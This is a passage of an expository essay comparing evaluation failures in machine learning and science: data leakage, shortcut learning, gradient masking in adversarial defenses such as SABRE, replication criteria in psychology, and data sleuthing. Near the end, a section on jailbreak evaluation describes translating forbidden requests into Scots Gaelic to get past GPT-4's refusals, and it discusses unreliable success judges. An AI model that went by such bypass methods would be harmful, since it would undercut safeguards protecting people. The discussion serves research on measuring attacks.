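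| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint counted 329 papers in 17 fields that were affected by data leakage, based on 20 reviews by other researchers. The journal version drew on 22 reviews but counted only 294 papers, also in 17 fields. Their latest list, from May 2024, draws on 41 reviews and has 648 papers in 30 fields. The drop in the journal version probably came from stricter counting. For example, the preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of radiology, while the latest list counts only 16 of them.

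Kapoor and Narayanan gathered whatever reviews they could find, so these totals are not rates. They regard the totals as lower bounds, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Individual reviews give some idea of how common leakage can be. It affected 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions and 22 of 30 in computer security, so security researchers also make this error.

### Predicting civil wars

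Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed research on civil war prediction, and described this work in most detail in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021). Political scientists had started to use complex methods for these predictions, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Several papers reported that these methods far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

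Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which 15 predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data. Twelve of the 15 came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of the twelve, all published in leading journals. These were the only four of the twelve that claimed a large advantage for complex methods.

The most striking error was in the paper by Muchlinski and co-workers, who filled in missing test data with a calculation that used both the training data and the test data, including the test outcomes. More than 95% of the test values were missing, which they did not report, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values at all. Suppose that countries at war in the training data tend to be poor, and that income is missing from the test data. The calculation will tend to fill in a low income wherever the test outcome is "war". A model that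 has learned to associate poverty with war will then seem to predict the war, even though the outcome was used to fill in the income.

The error spread through reuse. Colaresi and Mahmood trained and tested their models on a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and co-workers had filled in, and so did Wang. Each paper seemed to confirm the original finding independently. Wang was critiquing the original work but did not notice the leak, and it was also missed in another published critique.

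Kaufman and co-workers made a different mistake. Three of the variables they used to predict civil war recorded civil wars according to other datasets. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed all such variables, no model did better than predicting that each country would have the same outcome as the previous year.

They measured three of the papers by AUC, the chance that a model rates war as more likely in a randomly chosen case of war than in a randomly chosen case of peace. After correction, the complex model's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to about 0.01 in Wang's paper and disappeared in the other three.

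Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors by reading the code. Rerunning the original code did not reveal them. It gave almost the same numbers for three of the papers, and for Muchlinski's it gave the same ranking of the models, though some of the numbers differed substantially. A reader could not have found the errors in the text of the papers either.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. It gives the example of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colors apart, despite having poor color vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

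Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with small pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned to classify them and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

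A classifier could have passed the original test by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same kind can't show which one it used. To find out, someone has to notice that shape and position always went together, and then make pictures in which they don't.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found shortcut learning in networks that several teams had built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The teams had typically taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so a network could get the right answer by recognizing the source.

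DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their network did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models lost as much. The original network also lost as much when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it.

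DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues in the images. X-rays carry letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive X-ray and rose for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. They also trained a second network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added and removed letters and annotations. Real signs of the disease were therefore available to a network, along with much easier cues.

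Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. In both the American and Spanish data, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays, so a network could use position as a shortcut in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from actual signs of disease.

One way to find such cues is to build a detector that responds only to a particular cue and test whether it can classify the images. With this method, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast helped separate positive X-rays from negative ones in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that more data alone does not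 solve the problem. A larger collection from the same sources would contain the same cues.

Much larger models also take shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading AI models on six medical benchmarks that combine pictures and text. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the picture, so a high score was poor evidence that a model could interpret pictures.

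### Leakage in a test of attacks

A similar problem arises in security research on membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. These attacks matter for privacy and copyright. To test one, researchers need some texts that were in the training data (members) and some that weren't (non-members). Developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have often used dates instead, treating older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members.

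But old and new texts differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. An article that mentions a recent election must be a non-member, and anyone can tell without access to the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested "blind" methods that look only at the texts. These methods beat the best membership inference attacks on eight published datasets. A high score on such a dataset therefore doesn't show that an attack has extracted anything from the model.

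In Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme this is sampling bias, because the members and non-members in the test differ in age as well as membership. The error made attacks look stronger than they were, whereas gradient masking does this for defenses. Researchers working on attacks or defenses can choose a test that makes their own method look better than it is.

### Where the comparison holds

| | Gradient masking | Data leakage | Shortcut learning |
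|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | In the attack, which serves as the measuring instrument | In the training and test data, or the split between them | In the cue that the model learned |
| Does rerunning the code reveal it? | No. Thermometer encoding scored 80% again | No. The civil war results came out much as before | No. New X-rays from the same sources don't reveal it either |
| What exposes it | An attack that works around the gradient or doesn't need it | Reading the code, then repeating the analysis with clean data | Data from elsewhere, or changing the suspected cue |
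| What is left after correction | Often nothing. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse | Almost no lead over logistic regression | Some real ability, though for the X-ray models only a minority of the score |

The second row shows the clearest similarity. An exact rerun repeats each of these errors, so it makes a misleading number look better supported than it is. Reusing data or code also spreads them. Two later teams of political scientists relied on a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and co-workers had filled in, and a fault in four popular libraries could have misled anyone who ran a standard gradient attack with them.

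Similar checks also help with all three. A method with less information should do worse than one with more. If an attack with limited access to the model beats one with full access, the full-access attack is broken. If a membership inference attack that uses the model loses to a method that never consults it, or a model answers questions about a picture it never received, the test isn't measuring what it was meant to measure. These checks take little effort and don't require knowing in advance what is wrong.

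Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to test data, which suggests a direct link with data leakage. Developers who change a defense after the attack can no longer use that attack as a fair test and need a new one designed for the changed defense. If they reuse the old attack, they have in effect trained the defense on the test data.

### Where it fails

Gradient masking may not add a fault to the classifier itself. The rounding classifier gives the same labels as the one without rounding, and only the attack's result changes. But a network that reads the letters on an X-ray has learned the wrong rule and will make mistakes at another hospital, even if nobody tests it there. Leakage is closer to gradient masking because it mainly damages the evaluation. Sometimes the cause is a bug in the code, like the one that masked SABRE's gradients. But Kapoor and Narayanan do not class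 vulnerability to adversarial examples as leakage; they treat it as a separate problem of models that fail on data unlike their test data.

Correcting for gradient masking also still leaves only an upper bound on accuracy, whereas correcting data leakage gives an ordinary estimate. After Kapoor and Narayanan properly separated the training and test data, the new AUC could be too high or too low, but by a calculable margin. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All left 9% accuracy, but two of their checks still indicated a problem, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of the same kind of defense to nearly zero.

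Shortcut learning is more like gradient masking in this respect, because no test can conclusively rule out either one. Passing a test at a new hospital rules out the shortcuts that fail there, but the model may use others that work at both the new hospital and the original one. A shortcut that works in every hospital where doctors use the model may do little harm, whereas anyone who finds a better attack can still exploit a masked weakness.

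Gradient masking is shortcut learning when a model learns it during adversarial training, which rewards the model for withstanding the attack used in training. The model is supposed to do this by becoming robust, but it can also do it by making its gradients point in useless directions. Such a model fails against other attacks, much as the star and moon network failed when the shapes moved. Athalye and colleagues distinguish this learned masking from the kind that developers build in. The finding that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings suggests that learned masking still happens.

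### Do checklists work equally well?

If these errors are the same kind, similar remedies should work about equally well on them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which researchers argue that their results are free of each type of leakage. Pintor and colleagues' six checks serve a similar purpose for attacks. Both teams tested their remedy mostly on errors that someone had already found. The info sheets would have revealed the leakage in all four civil war papers, but Kapoor and Narayanan knew what to look for when they filled them in.

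A fairer trial would use new papers. A conference could require half of its defense papers, chosen at random, to report the six checks, and a journal in political science or medicine could do the same with info sheets. Specialists who didn't know which group each paper was in would then attack every defense and review every applied paper's code. If info sheets greatly reduced leakage while the six checks hardly reduced the number of broken defenses, that would suggest that leakage, unlike gradient masking, comes mostly from known mistakes. The thirteen defenses from 2020 give some reason to expect this result, since their developers already knew about gradient masking and had tried to rule it out.

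## What a break proves and what a failed replication proves

Specialists in that trial would count broken defenses, which makes sense only if a break settles whether a defense is as strong as its developers claimed. Failed replications are harder to count because a single failure seldom shows that the original finding was wrong.

### One replication and thirteen criteria

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The replications succeeded for 151 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims, and weighting each paper equally lowers the figure to 49.3%. In about 40% of papers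 the replication found no significant effect, and in about 10% it found a significant effect with a different pattern.

SCORE also applied twelve other criteria, and the thirteen success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. An invented pair of studies with SCORE's median values shows how the criteria can disagree. Suppose the original had 206 people and found a correlation of 0.25, and the replication had 545 people and found 0.10.

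| Criterion | Result for the invented pair | Verdict | SCORE papers that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled give a significant effect | p is about 0.0001 | Success | 74.8% |
| The replication is significant, with the same pattern | p is about 0.02 | Success | 49.3% |
| The original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 0.25 is outside 0.02 to 0.18 | Failure | 28.6% |

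Pooling is the most lenient criterion because it counts the original study's evidence again. The confidence interval is the strictest, partly because a replication also fails if its effect is much larger than the original.

In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, Lakens (2026) objected to taking the median of thirteen answers to different questions. He thinks replicators should ask whether the same statistical rule lets them make the original claim again, and whether the effect size differs meaningfully. The invented pair passes the first test and probably fails the second, so even two criteria can give conflicting results.

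A reanalysis of SCORE suggests that better criteria wouldn't help much. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) simulated studies with the characteristics of those in SCORE and found that, with typical sample sizes, none of the methods could reliably tell whether a replication had succeeded. One original study and one replication often don't contain enough information. When they used methods that correct for bias in the original study to combine each pair, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. Many of the original effects may therefore be real but much smaller than reported.

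Replicators tend to word their conclusions cautiously. One SCORE team tested a finding by Tsay (2014) that people without musical training can pick the winner of a music contest from silent six-second clips, but their participants couldn't do it. In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, the team concluded that the original result "may have been a false positive finding" and asked for more replications.

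### The experimenter's regress

A replication can fail by chance or because it differs from the original in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone who repeats it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus the original claim was about, and the original paper may not make that clear.

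Psychologists disagreed about what failed replications prove after the Open Science Collaboration's Reproducibility Project published replications of 100 psychology studies in 2015. Nearly all the original studies had reported significant effects, but only 36% of the replications found one. Daniel Gilbert and three co-authors replied in 2016 that many of the replications weren't faithful. In one case, the original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also pointed out that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with 15% when they hadn't. But authors who doubt their own finding may be less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. The Open Science Collaboration answered that the data didn't yet support either optimism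 or pessimism.

The sociologist Harry Collins called a general form of this problem the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves. Other teams built detectors and found nothing, and Weber could answer that their detectors weren't good enough. To know whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were any waves to detect, but they needed a working detector to find out.

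A failed attack on a defense leads to the same regress. We can't tell whether the attack was any good without knowing whether the defense is weak, which is what we ran the attack to find out. A successful attack avoids this problem because anyone can check the altered picture by measuring the change and running the classifier, without trusting the attack that produced it. In the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) calls this one good thing about security. In most fields, a researcher who thinks a colleague is wrong can only "complain bitterly and hope that someone listens", whereas a security researcher can break the colleague's defense.

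### The gray picture

The post is about SABRE, the defense with a bug in its evaluation code. Diallo and Patras developed SABRE, which filters each picture before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

Carlini could tell from the paper alone that something was wrong, because it gave accuracies at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square $g$. A classifier without randomness gives $g$ a single label, so

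$$\mathrm{RA} \le \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(g)=y_i \,\} \le \text{share of the most common label}.$$

With ten equally common labels, the limit is 10% whatever the defense does. It is slightly higher for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, because 1,135 of its 10,000 test pictures show a 1. Carlini gives two figures for what the SABRE paper claimed at this budget, over 60% in the blog post and about 93% in his technical note, and both are impossible.

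The paper had other warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.6% without an attack and 95.7% under a gradient attack with 20 steps. Diallo and Patras explained that SABRE removes noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that if so, an attack that changed nothing would have left accuracy lower than theirs did. The paper also reported 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on handwritten digits, where a correct implementation reaches over 90%, so the baseline was badly under-tuned as well. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist and a picture of the paper, it identified both the impossible figure and the gain in accuracy under attack.

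This shows that the evaluation of SABRE was wrong, but not how robust SABRE is. For someone who views a defense as a theorem, a wrong evaluation would already be enough to reject it, but Carlini went on to attack SABRE anyway.

### Four releases of one defense

Diallo and Patras evaluated SABRE with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which skips a non-differentiable step when computing the gradient. SABRE's filter was already differentiable, so the technique only threw away a useful gradient. Carlini changed one line to remove the technique and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and to 0% with 100 steps instead of seven. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 0%.

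Diallo and Patras accepted this result but released new code, and did so twice more after further attacks:

| Release | Change to the defense | Carlini's change to the attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Use the filter's real gradient | 0% |
| Second | Round each value to one decimal place | Skip the rounding when computing the gradient | 0% |
| Third, May 2024 | Round to eight levels inside the filter | Leave the rounding out while searching | 0% |
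| Fourth, June 2024 | Remove all rounding | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The second release used a custom rounding function that was differentiable, but its gradient was negative almost everywhere, so following it led an attack directly away from the adversarial examples. In the third release the gradient was exactly zero, and the model seemed to keep about 90% accuracy until Carlini attacked it without the rounding. He restored the rounding before measuring the final result, so the adversarial examples fooled the complete defense.

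The breaks weren't all equally complete. For handwritten digits, the second release rounded every value to 0 or 1, and Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of the pictures. Rounding gives some protection there, because at ε = 0.3 an attacker can raise a black pixel only from 0 to 0.3, which still rounds to 0. But a 2017 paper had reported that attacks succeeded only 13% of the time against rounding alone, so SABRE seemed to make the model weaker. For the same release's CIFAR-10 result, Carlini attacked a model he had trained himself with the published code, because Diallo and Patras hadn't supplied one. He got theirs only in late May, after six weeks, six emails to them and a request for help to the conference's program chairs. By then he had already published his post.

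Diallo and Patras gave contradictory accounts of which of these programs was SABRE. They first said that rounding had always been part of the defense, and that they had left it out of the paper because it was a minor detail. Carlini answered that if rounding was necessary, the paper should have described it, and if it wasn't, the paper's defense was insecure without it. When Diallo and Patras released the fourth version, which has no rounding, they said it matched the original experiments. But it can't be the original, because it doesn't reproduce the paper's score.

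Gilbert made a similar complaint about replications. In both cases, the original authors could say that the critics had tested something else. Carlini could answer much faster, though, and broke the third release on the day the final changes arrived. A psychologist testing a revised version of an effect has to recruit hundreds of new people.

It was also unclear what SABRE was supposed to withstand. The paper described it as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". Diallo and Patras later explained that by an adaptive attack they meant choosing the strongest of several existing attacks for each picture. They considered attacks designed for SABRE and attacks that don't use gradients outside the paper's scope. Carlini replied that hundreds of defenses already withstand a fixed list of attacks, and that an attacker who can compute a gradient can always choose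 to ignore it.

Even this narrower claim failed for the first release. The first break on handwritten digits used the paper's own attack, with the same seven steps and a correct gradient. A break therefore refutes a claim about a particular program and threat model, and SABRE's developers could answer it only by changing the program or the claim.

### How far each result should change our minds

We can compare the strength of this evidence with some simple probabilities. Let $\pi$ be the chance that an effect is real before the replication, $w$ the replication's power (the chance that it detects a real effect), and $\alpha$ its false positive rate. After a failure,

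$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{\pi(1-w)}{\pi(1-w)+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)} .$$

Suppose an effect is as likely to be real as not, and the replication has 90% power and a 5% false positive rate. If the replication fails, the chance that the effect is real is 0.05/0.525, or about 10%. If real effects instead fail to replicate 40% of the time, because of small samples or differences between the studies, that chance is about 30%.

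The second case may be realistic even for SCORE, whose replications had a median power of 99.6%, because that was the power to detect an effect as large as the original one. The median correlation in the replications was 0.10, and a study of 545 people has only about 65% power to detect a correlation of that size. Even a perfect copy of the original study would therefore fail to detect a real effect that small about a third of the time.

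For a defense, the corresponding quantity is the chance that an attack exposes it if it is weak. If that chance is 30%, and one defense in ten is as robust as claimed, a failed attack raises the chance that a defense is robust from 10% to only about 14%. Ten failed attacks would raise it to about 80% if the attacks were independent. But attacks usually miss the same weaknesses, so ten failures are much weaker evidence than that.

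These examples start from different prior chances. To compare the evidence itself, we can look at how much each result multiplies the odds that the original claim is true:

| Result | Effect on the odds of the original claim |
|---|---|
| Replication succeeds, with 90% power | Multiplied by 18 |
| Replication fails, with 90% power | Divided by 9.5 |
| Replication fails, with 60% power | Divided by 2.4 |
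| Attack fails, having had a 30% chance of exposing a weak defense | Multiplied by 1.4 |
| Attack succeeds on enough pictures, and someone has checked them | Reduced to zero |

A replication can considerably raise or lower the odds that a finding is true. A successful attack proves that a defense is broken, but a failed attack is almost no evidence that the defense works unless we have reason to think the attack was strong.

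The number of pictures tested matters because most defense papers claim a percentage. One adversarial example refutes the claim that a model withstands every permitted change to every picture. But to refute the claim that it withstands them on 61.8% of pictures, an attacker has to fool it on clearly more than 38.2% of a fair sample. Zhang and colleagues attacked Ensemble Everything Everywhere on only 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, and 11 survived. That sample was large enough, because if the true figure had been 61.8%, the chance of 11 or fewer of 100 random pictures surviving would have been below one in $10^{24}$.

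A failed replication also estimates the size of the effect, while a break only lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. The invented replication, for example, puts the correlation between 0.02 and 0.18. Psychologists may therefore end up less sure than machine learning researchers that the original claim was wrong, but with a better estimate of the true value.

### Testing an attack on planted examples

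Replicators can calculate their power from the sample size. No such formula exists for attacks, but Zimmermann and colleagues found a way to check an attack's power by planting adversarial examples for it to find. Their binarization test works on one test picture at a time:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Make random copies of the picture with changes well inside the limit, and other copies with changes exactly at the limit.
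3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the slightly changed copies in class 0 and the copies at the limit in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the developers' attack on the new classifier. At least one permitted change now turns class 0 into class 1, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If random changes succeed nearly as often, the test was too easy to show anything.

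The score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and 95% is a pass. Most of the network stays the same, so anything that masks its gradients should still obstruct the attack.

If a defense detects and rejects suspicious pictures, the planted examples have to get past the detector too. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything, so Zimmermann and colleagues added a reversed test, in which the attack has to find a picture that the detector rejects.

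Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, all of them much weaker than reported. Eleven of the original evaluations failed it, including those of two defenses that had not been broken before. In the first, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time, and some of the network's internal statistics shifted during the attack. After the researchers froze these statistics and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, it found the planted examples 100% of the time, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60% to about 1%. The second defense used a detector that its developers' attack had ignored. An attack that accounted for the detector lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

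Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the label the model had predicted instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The test missed this flaw because its new classifier is always right before the attack. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

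Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the improved attacks that had broken the thirteen defenses, and four of those attacks failed the test. The breaks they produced are still valid, because an attack can be weak in general and still find enough adversarial examples to refute a robustness claim. Developers who want to support such a claim need an attack that would have found nearly all the adversarial examples.

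Passing the test is moderate evidence at best that an evaluation is sound. Two of thirteen flawed evaluations passed, compared with nine of the thirteen improved attacks. If nine in ten evaluations were flawed, about two-thirds of those that passed would be flawed. This is only a rough guide, because the counts are small and all the defenses were weak.

Physicists tried a similar remedy in the dispute over gravitational waves. They fed electrical pulses of known strength into the detectors, and Weber's method of analysis detected fewer of them than his critics' did. He could still object that real gravitational waves might not resemble the pulses. A planted adversarial example might likewise be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Zimmermann and colleagues advise developers with unusual designs to build their own version of the test.

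### Attacks that break the rules

A break is conclusive only if someone has checked the altered pictures, because attackers can make mistakes. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere seemed to bring accuracy close to zero, but its changes added up from round to round and exceeded the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured a total change of about 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255.

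Fort found the problem when he couldn't reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the total change. The attackers agreed within two days. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final pictures to disk and checking them with a separate program that has only the original pictures and the original defense. Measuring the change in a CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,072 subtractions. The SCORE team had no comparably simple way to check whether a replication was faithful, and relied on reviewing each plan in advance.

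The first attack turned out to be invalid when checked, but the corrected attack also broke the defense. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own corrected attack, while Zhang and colleagues found 14%. He used a stronger model than the public version they had tested, so the two figures don't conflict. Both are far below the 48% accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

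Fort also objected that a change within the limit may alter what a picture shows, which measuring the size of the change can't rule out. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that his attack had altered within the limit, along with a short list of possible labels. Like the model, most people saw a road where the original was a house, and a mountain where the original was the sea. If a small change really turns a picture of a house into a picture of a road, the model isn't wrong to call it a road. Robust accuracy still counts that answer as an error because it is defined using the original label.

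Two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own altered pictures looked like the new label. Restoring the original 48% on CIFAR-100 would require at least 34 of every 100 test pictures to have changed meaning for people too. Researchers could check this by showing people a random sample of the altered pictures and letting them type any label.

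### When success depends on a judge

Language models have no ε to measure and often no correct label, so somebody has to judge whether an attack on one has succeeded. Souly and co-workers became suspicious of such judgments when they tried to repeat an earlier result, in which translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. They found that GPT-4 could agree to help and then give a useless answer. StrongREJECT, their 2024 test of jailbreaks, therefore gives a refusal zero and scores every other answer by how specific and convincing it is. Many published jailbreaks did much worse by this standard, and some of the methods that best avoided refusals also made the model's answers less competent.

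An unreliable judge also makes more searching dangerous. With pictures, trying more attacks can't produce a false break as long as somebody checks the results. But suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer, and that a judge wrongly calls 3% of its answers harmful. If an automated attack tries 100 prompts for each request and stops at the first apparent success, and the judge's errors are independent, the attack will seem to succeed on

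$$1-0.97^{100}\approx 95\%$$

of requests. This is the psychologist's problem of running many tests and reporting any success, except that here the error favors the attacker. A replicator can make a similar mistake by choosing analyses that are likely to find nothing, which some psychologists call null hacking.

Some attacks on language models still leave evidence that anyone can check, such as an email the model sent to the attacker. Checking a claim that an answer would help a criminal takes an expert, and two experts may disagree, just as SCORE's thirteen criteria give differing results.

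### Measuring false breaks and false failures

Researchers could measure how often attacks and replications give the wrong verdict by testing them on cases with known answers. For image defenses, they could give attack specialists 20 models with certificates and 20 with planted weaknesses, without revealing which were which. The specialists would report an accuracy for each model and submit their altered pictures to a separate checking program. A reported accuracy below the certified level would mean the break was false, and the share of planted weaknesses that nobody found would show how often attacks fail against weak defenses. For psychology, researchers could choose 20 effects that dozens of laboratories have confirmed and 20 that dozens have failed to find, and run one new replication of each.

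If the checking program caught every false break while single replications still sometimes failed for real effects and succeeded for false ones, breaks would be a different kind of evidence from failed replications. Language models would be the harder test of this difference. The same specialists could try to make one set of models send emails and another give harmful answers, and experts could review a random sample of the answers. If the experts rejected a large share of the apparent successes, jailbreak results would need repeated, independent confirmation, much as findings in psychology do.

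## Does it matter that the checker is hostile?

People who attack defenses are hostile in the sense that they usually gain when the defense fails, because a successful attack makes a publishable paper and a failed one seldom does. Researchers in other areas also check each other's work, but they vary in how hostile they are, and their methods differ in other ways too.

| Kind of checking | What the checker can use | What counts as success | Who judges it |
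|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a defense | The code, and often the trained model | Permitted changes that fool the model on enough pictures | Anyone who runs the model on the altered pictures |
| Data sleuthing | The published paper, sometimes the data | A number or image that can't be right | A journal or university, occasionally a court |
| Paid error-hunting | The paper, data and code, if the authors agree | An error, with more money for a worse one | The organizers |
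| Adversarial collaboration | New data from a study that both sides designed | A result that contradicts a prediction made beforehand | Neutral researchers, then everyone else |
| Cooperative reproduction | Whatever data and code the authors shared | The same numbers as in the paper | The checking team, following a fixed protocol |

### Impossible averages and repeated images

Data sleuths look for mistakes and signs of fraud in published papers, usually on their own initiative. One of their tools, the GRIM test, needs only arithmetic. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used the fact that whole-number answers add up to a whole number. Suppose a paper says that 20 people rated a product from 1 to 7 and that the mean was 3.47. If the answers add up to 69, the mean is 3.45, and if they add up to 70, it is 3.50. No set of 20 answers gives 3.47. In general, $N$ answers can produce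 a mean $m$, reported to two decimals, only if some whole number $k$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{k}{N}-m\right| \le 0.005 .$$

With 20 people, a mean can end in only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so the test would catch about 80% of means that someone made up at random. With 80 people it would catch about 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. About half of these (36) had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles and got it for nine, all of which contained a reporting error.

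An impossible mean doesn't show what went wrong. If one of the 20 people had skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 would give 3.47, and the only mistake would be failing to report the skipped answer. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, discusses cases in which critics misapplied the test. Carlini's argument about SABRE's accuracy at ε = 0.5 also exposed an impossible number without identifying the cause.

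The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik checks images by eye. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) found problematic images in 3.8% of 20,621 papers from 40 journals. At least half of the affected papers had features that suggested deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or altered copy. Any reader can compare two images, but they usually need the original files to find out whether an author copied one by accident.

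Accusing a colleague of fraud is riskier. In 2023 Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who had earlier shown how flexible analysis produces false findings, published posts on their blog, Data Colada, about four papers co-written by Francesca Gino of Harvard Business School. Excel files keep a hidden record of the order in which Excel calculates cells, and they used this record in one paper's data file to argue that someone had moved rows between experimental conditions. The suspicious rows strongly favored the paper's hypothesis. The three had told Harvard before publishing, and Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025) reports that the resulting investigation led to the loss of her job. Gino denies committing fraud.

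Gino sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million. The ACLU argued in *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023) that the law protects opinions as long as speakers share the facts behind them, and that lawsuits would otherwise silence critics of powerful people. The judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, Byrne (2024) reported in *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*. According to The Harvard Crimson, he dismissed every claim against the bloggers but let a contract claim against Harvard continue. Data Colada had explained that without a dismissal, the case would go to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence. In July 2025 the judge refused to make Gino pay the bloggers' legal costs.

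The bloggers could show readers the file, but they couldn't tell from it who had changed it or why. Someone who breaks a defense doesn't need to comment on its developers' honesty, so they are much less likely to be sued.

### Payment by the error

Software companies have long paid hackers who report bugs. University of Bern's *ERROR* describes a program that does the same for science, with a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs for 2024 to 2028. The organizers choose important psychology papers and find a specialist to examine each one. The specialist gets a base fee and a bonus that depends on how serious the organizers judge the errors to be. Authors who take part get 250 francs, according to Horizons (2024), which gives the reward for finding a mistake as 250 to 2,000 francs, though other accounts put the maximum at 2,500.

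Malte Elson, who co-founded the program, wrote in a 2025 letter to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *The ERROR project*, that the team had published four complete reviews out of about 100 planned, and that one had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. One in four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%. Even with more reviews, the estimate would be poor, because authors have to consent and those who expect trouble are presumably the most likely to refuse. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that two selected papers' authors had refused. By contrast, anyone can attack a defense whose code is public without the developer's permission.

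Finding an error also doesn't ensure a correction. Jan Wessel's paper was one of the first that ERROR examined. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, he said the journal's editor had decided that his errors needed no correction.

### Opponents who design the test together

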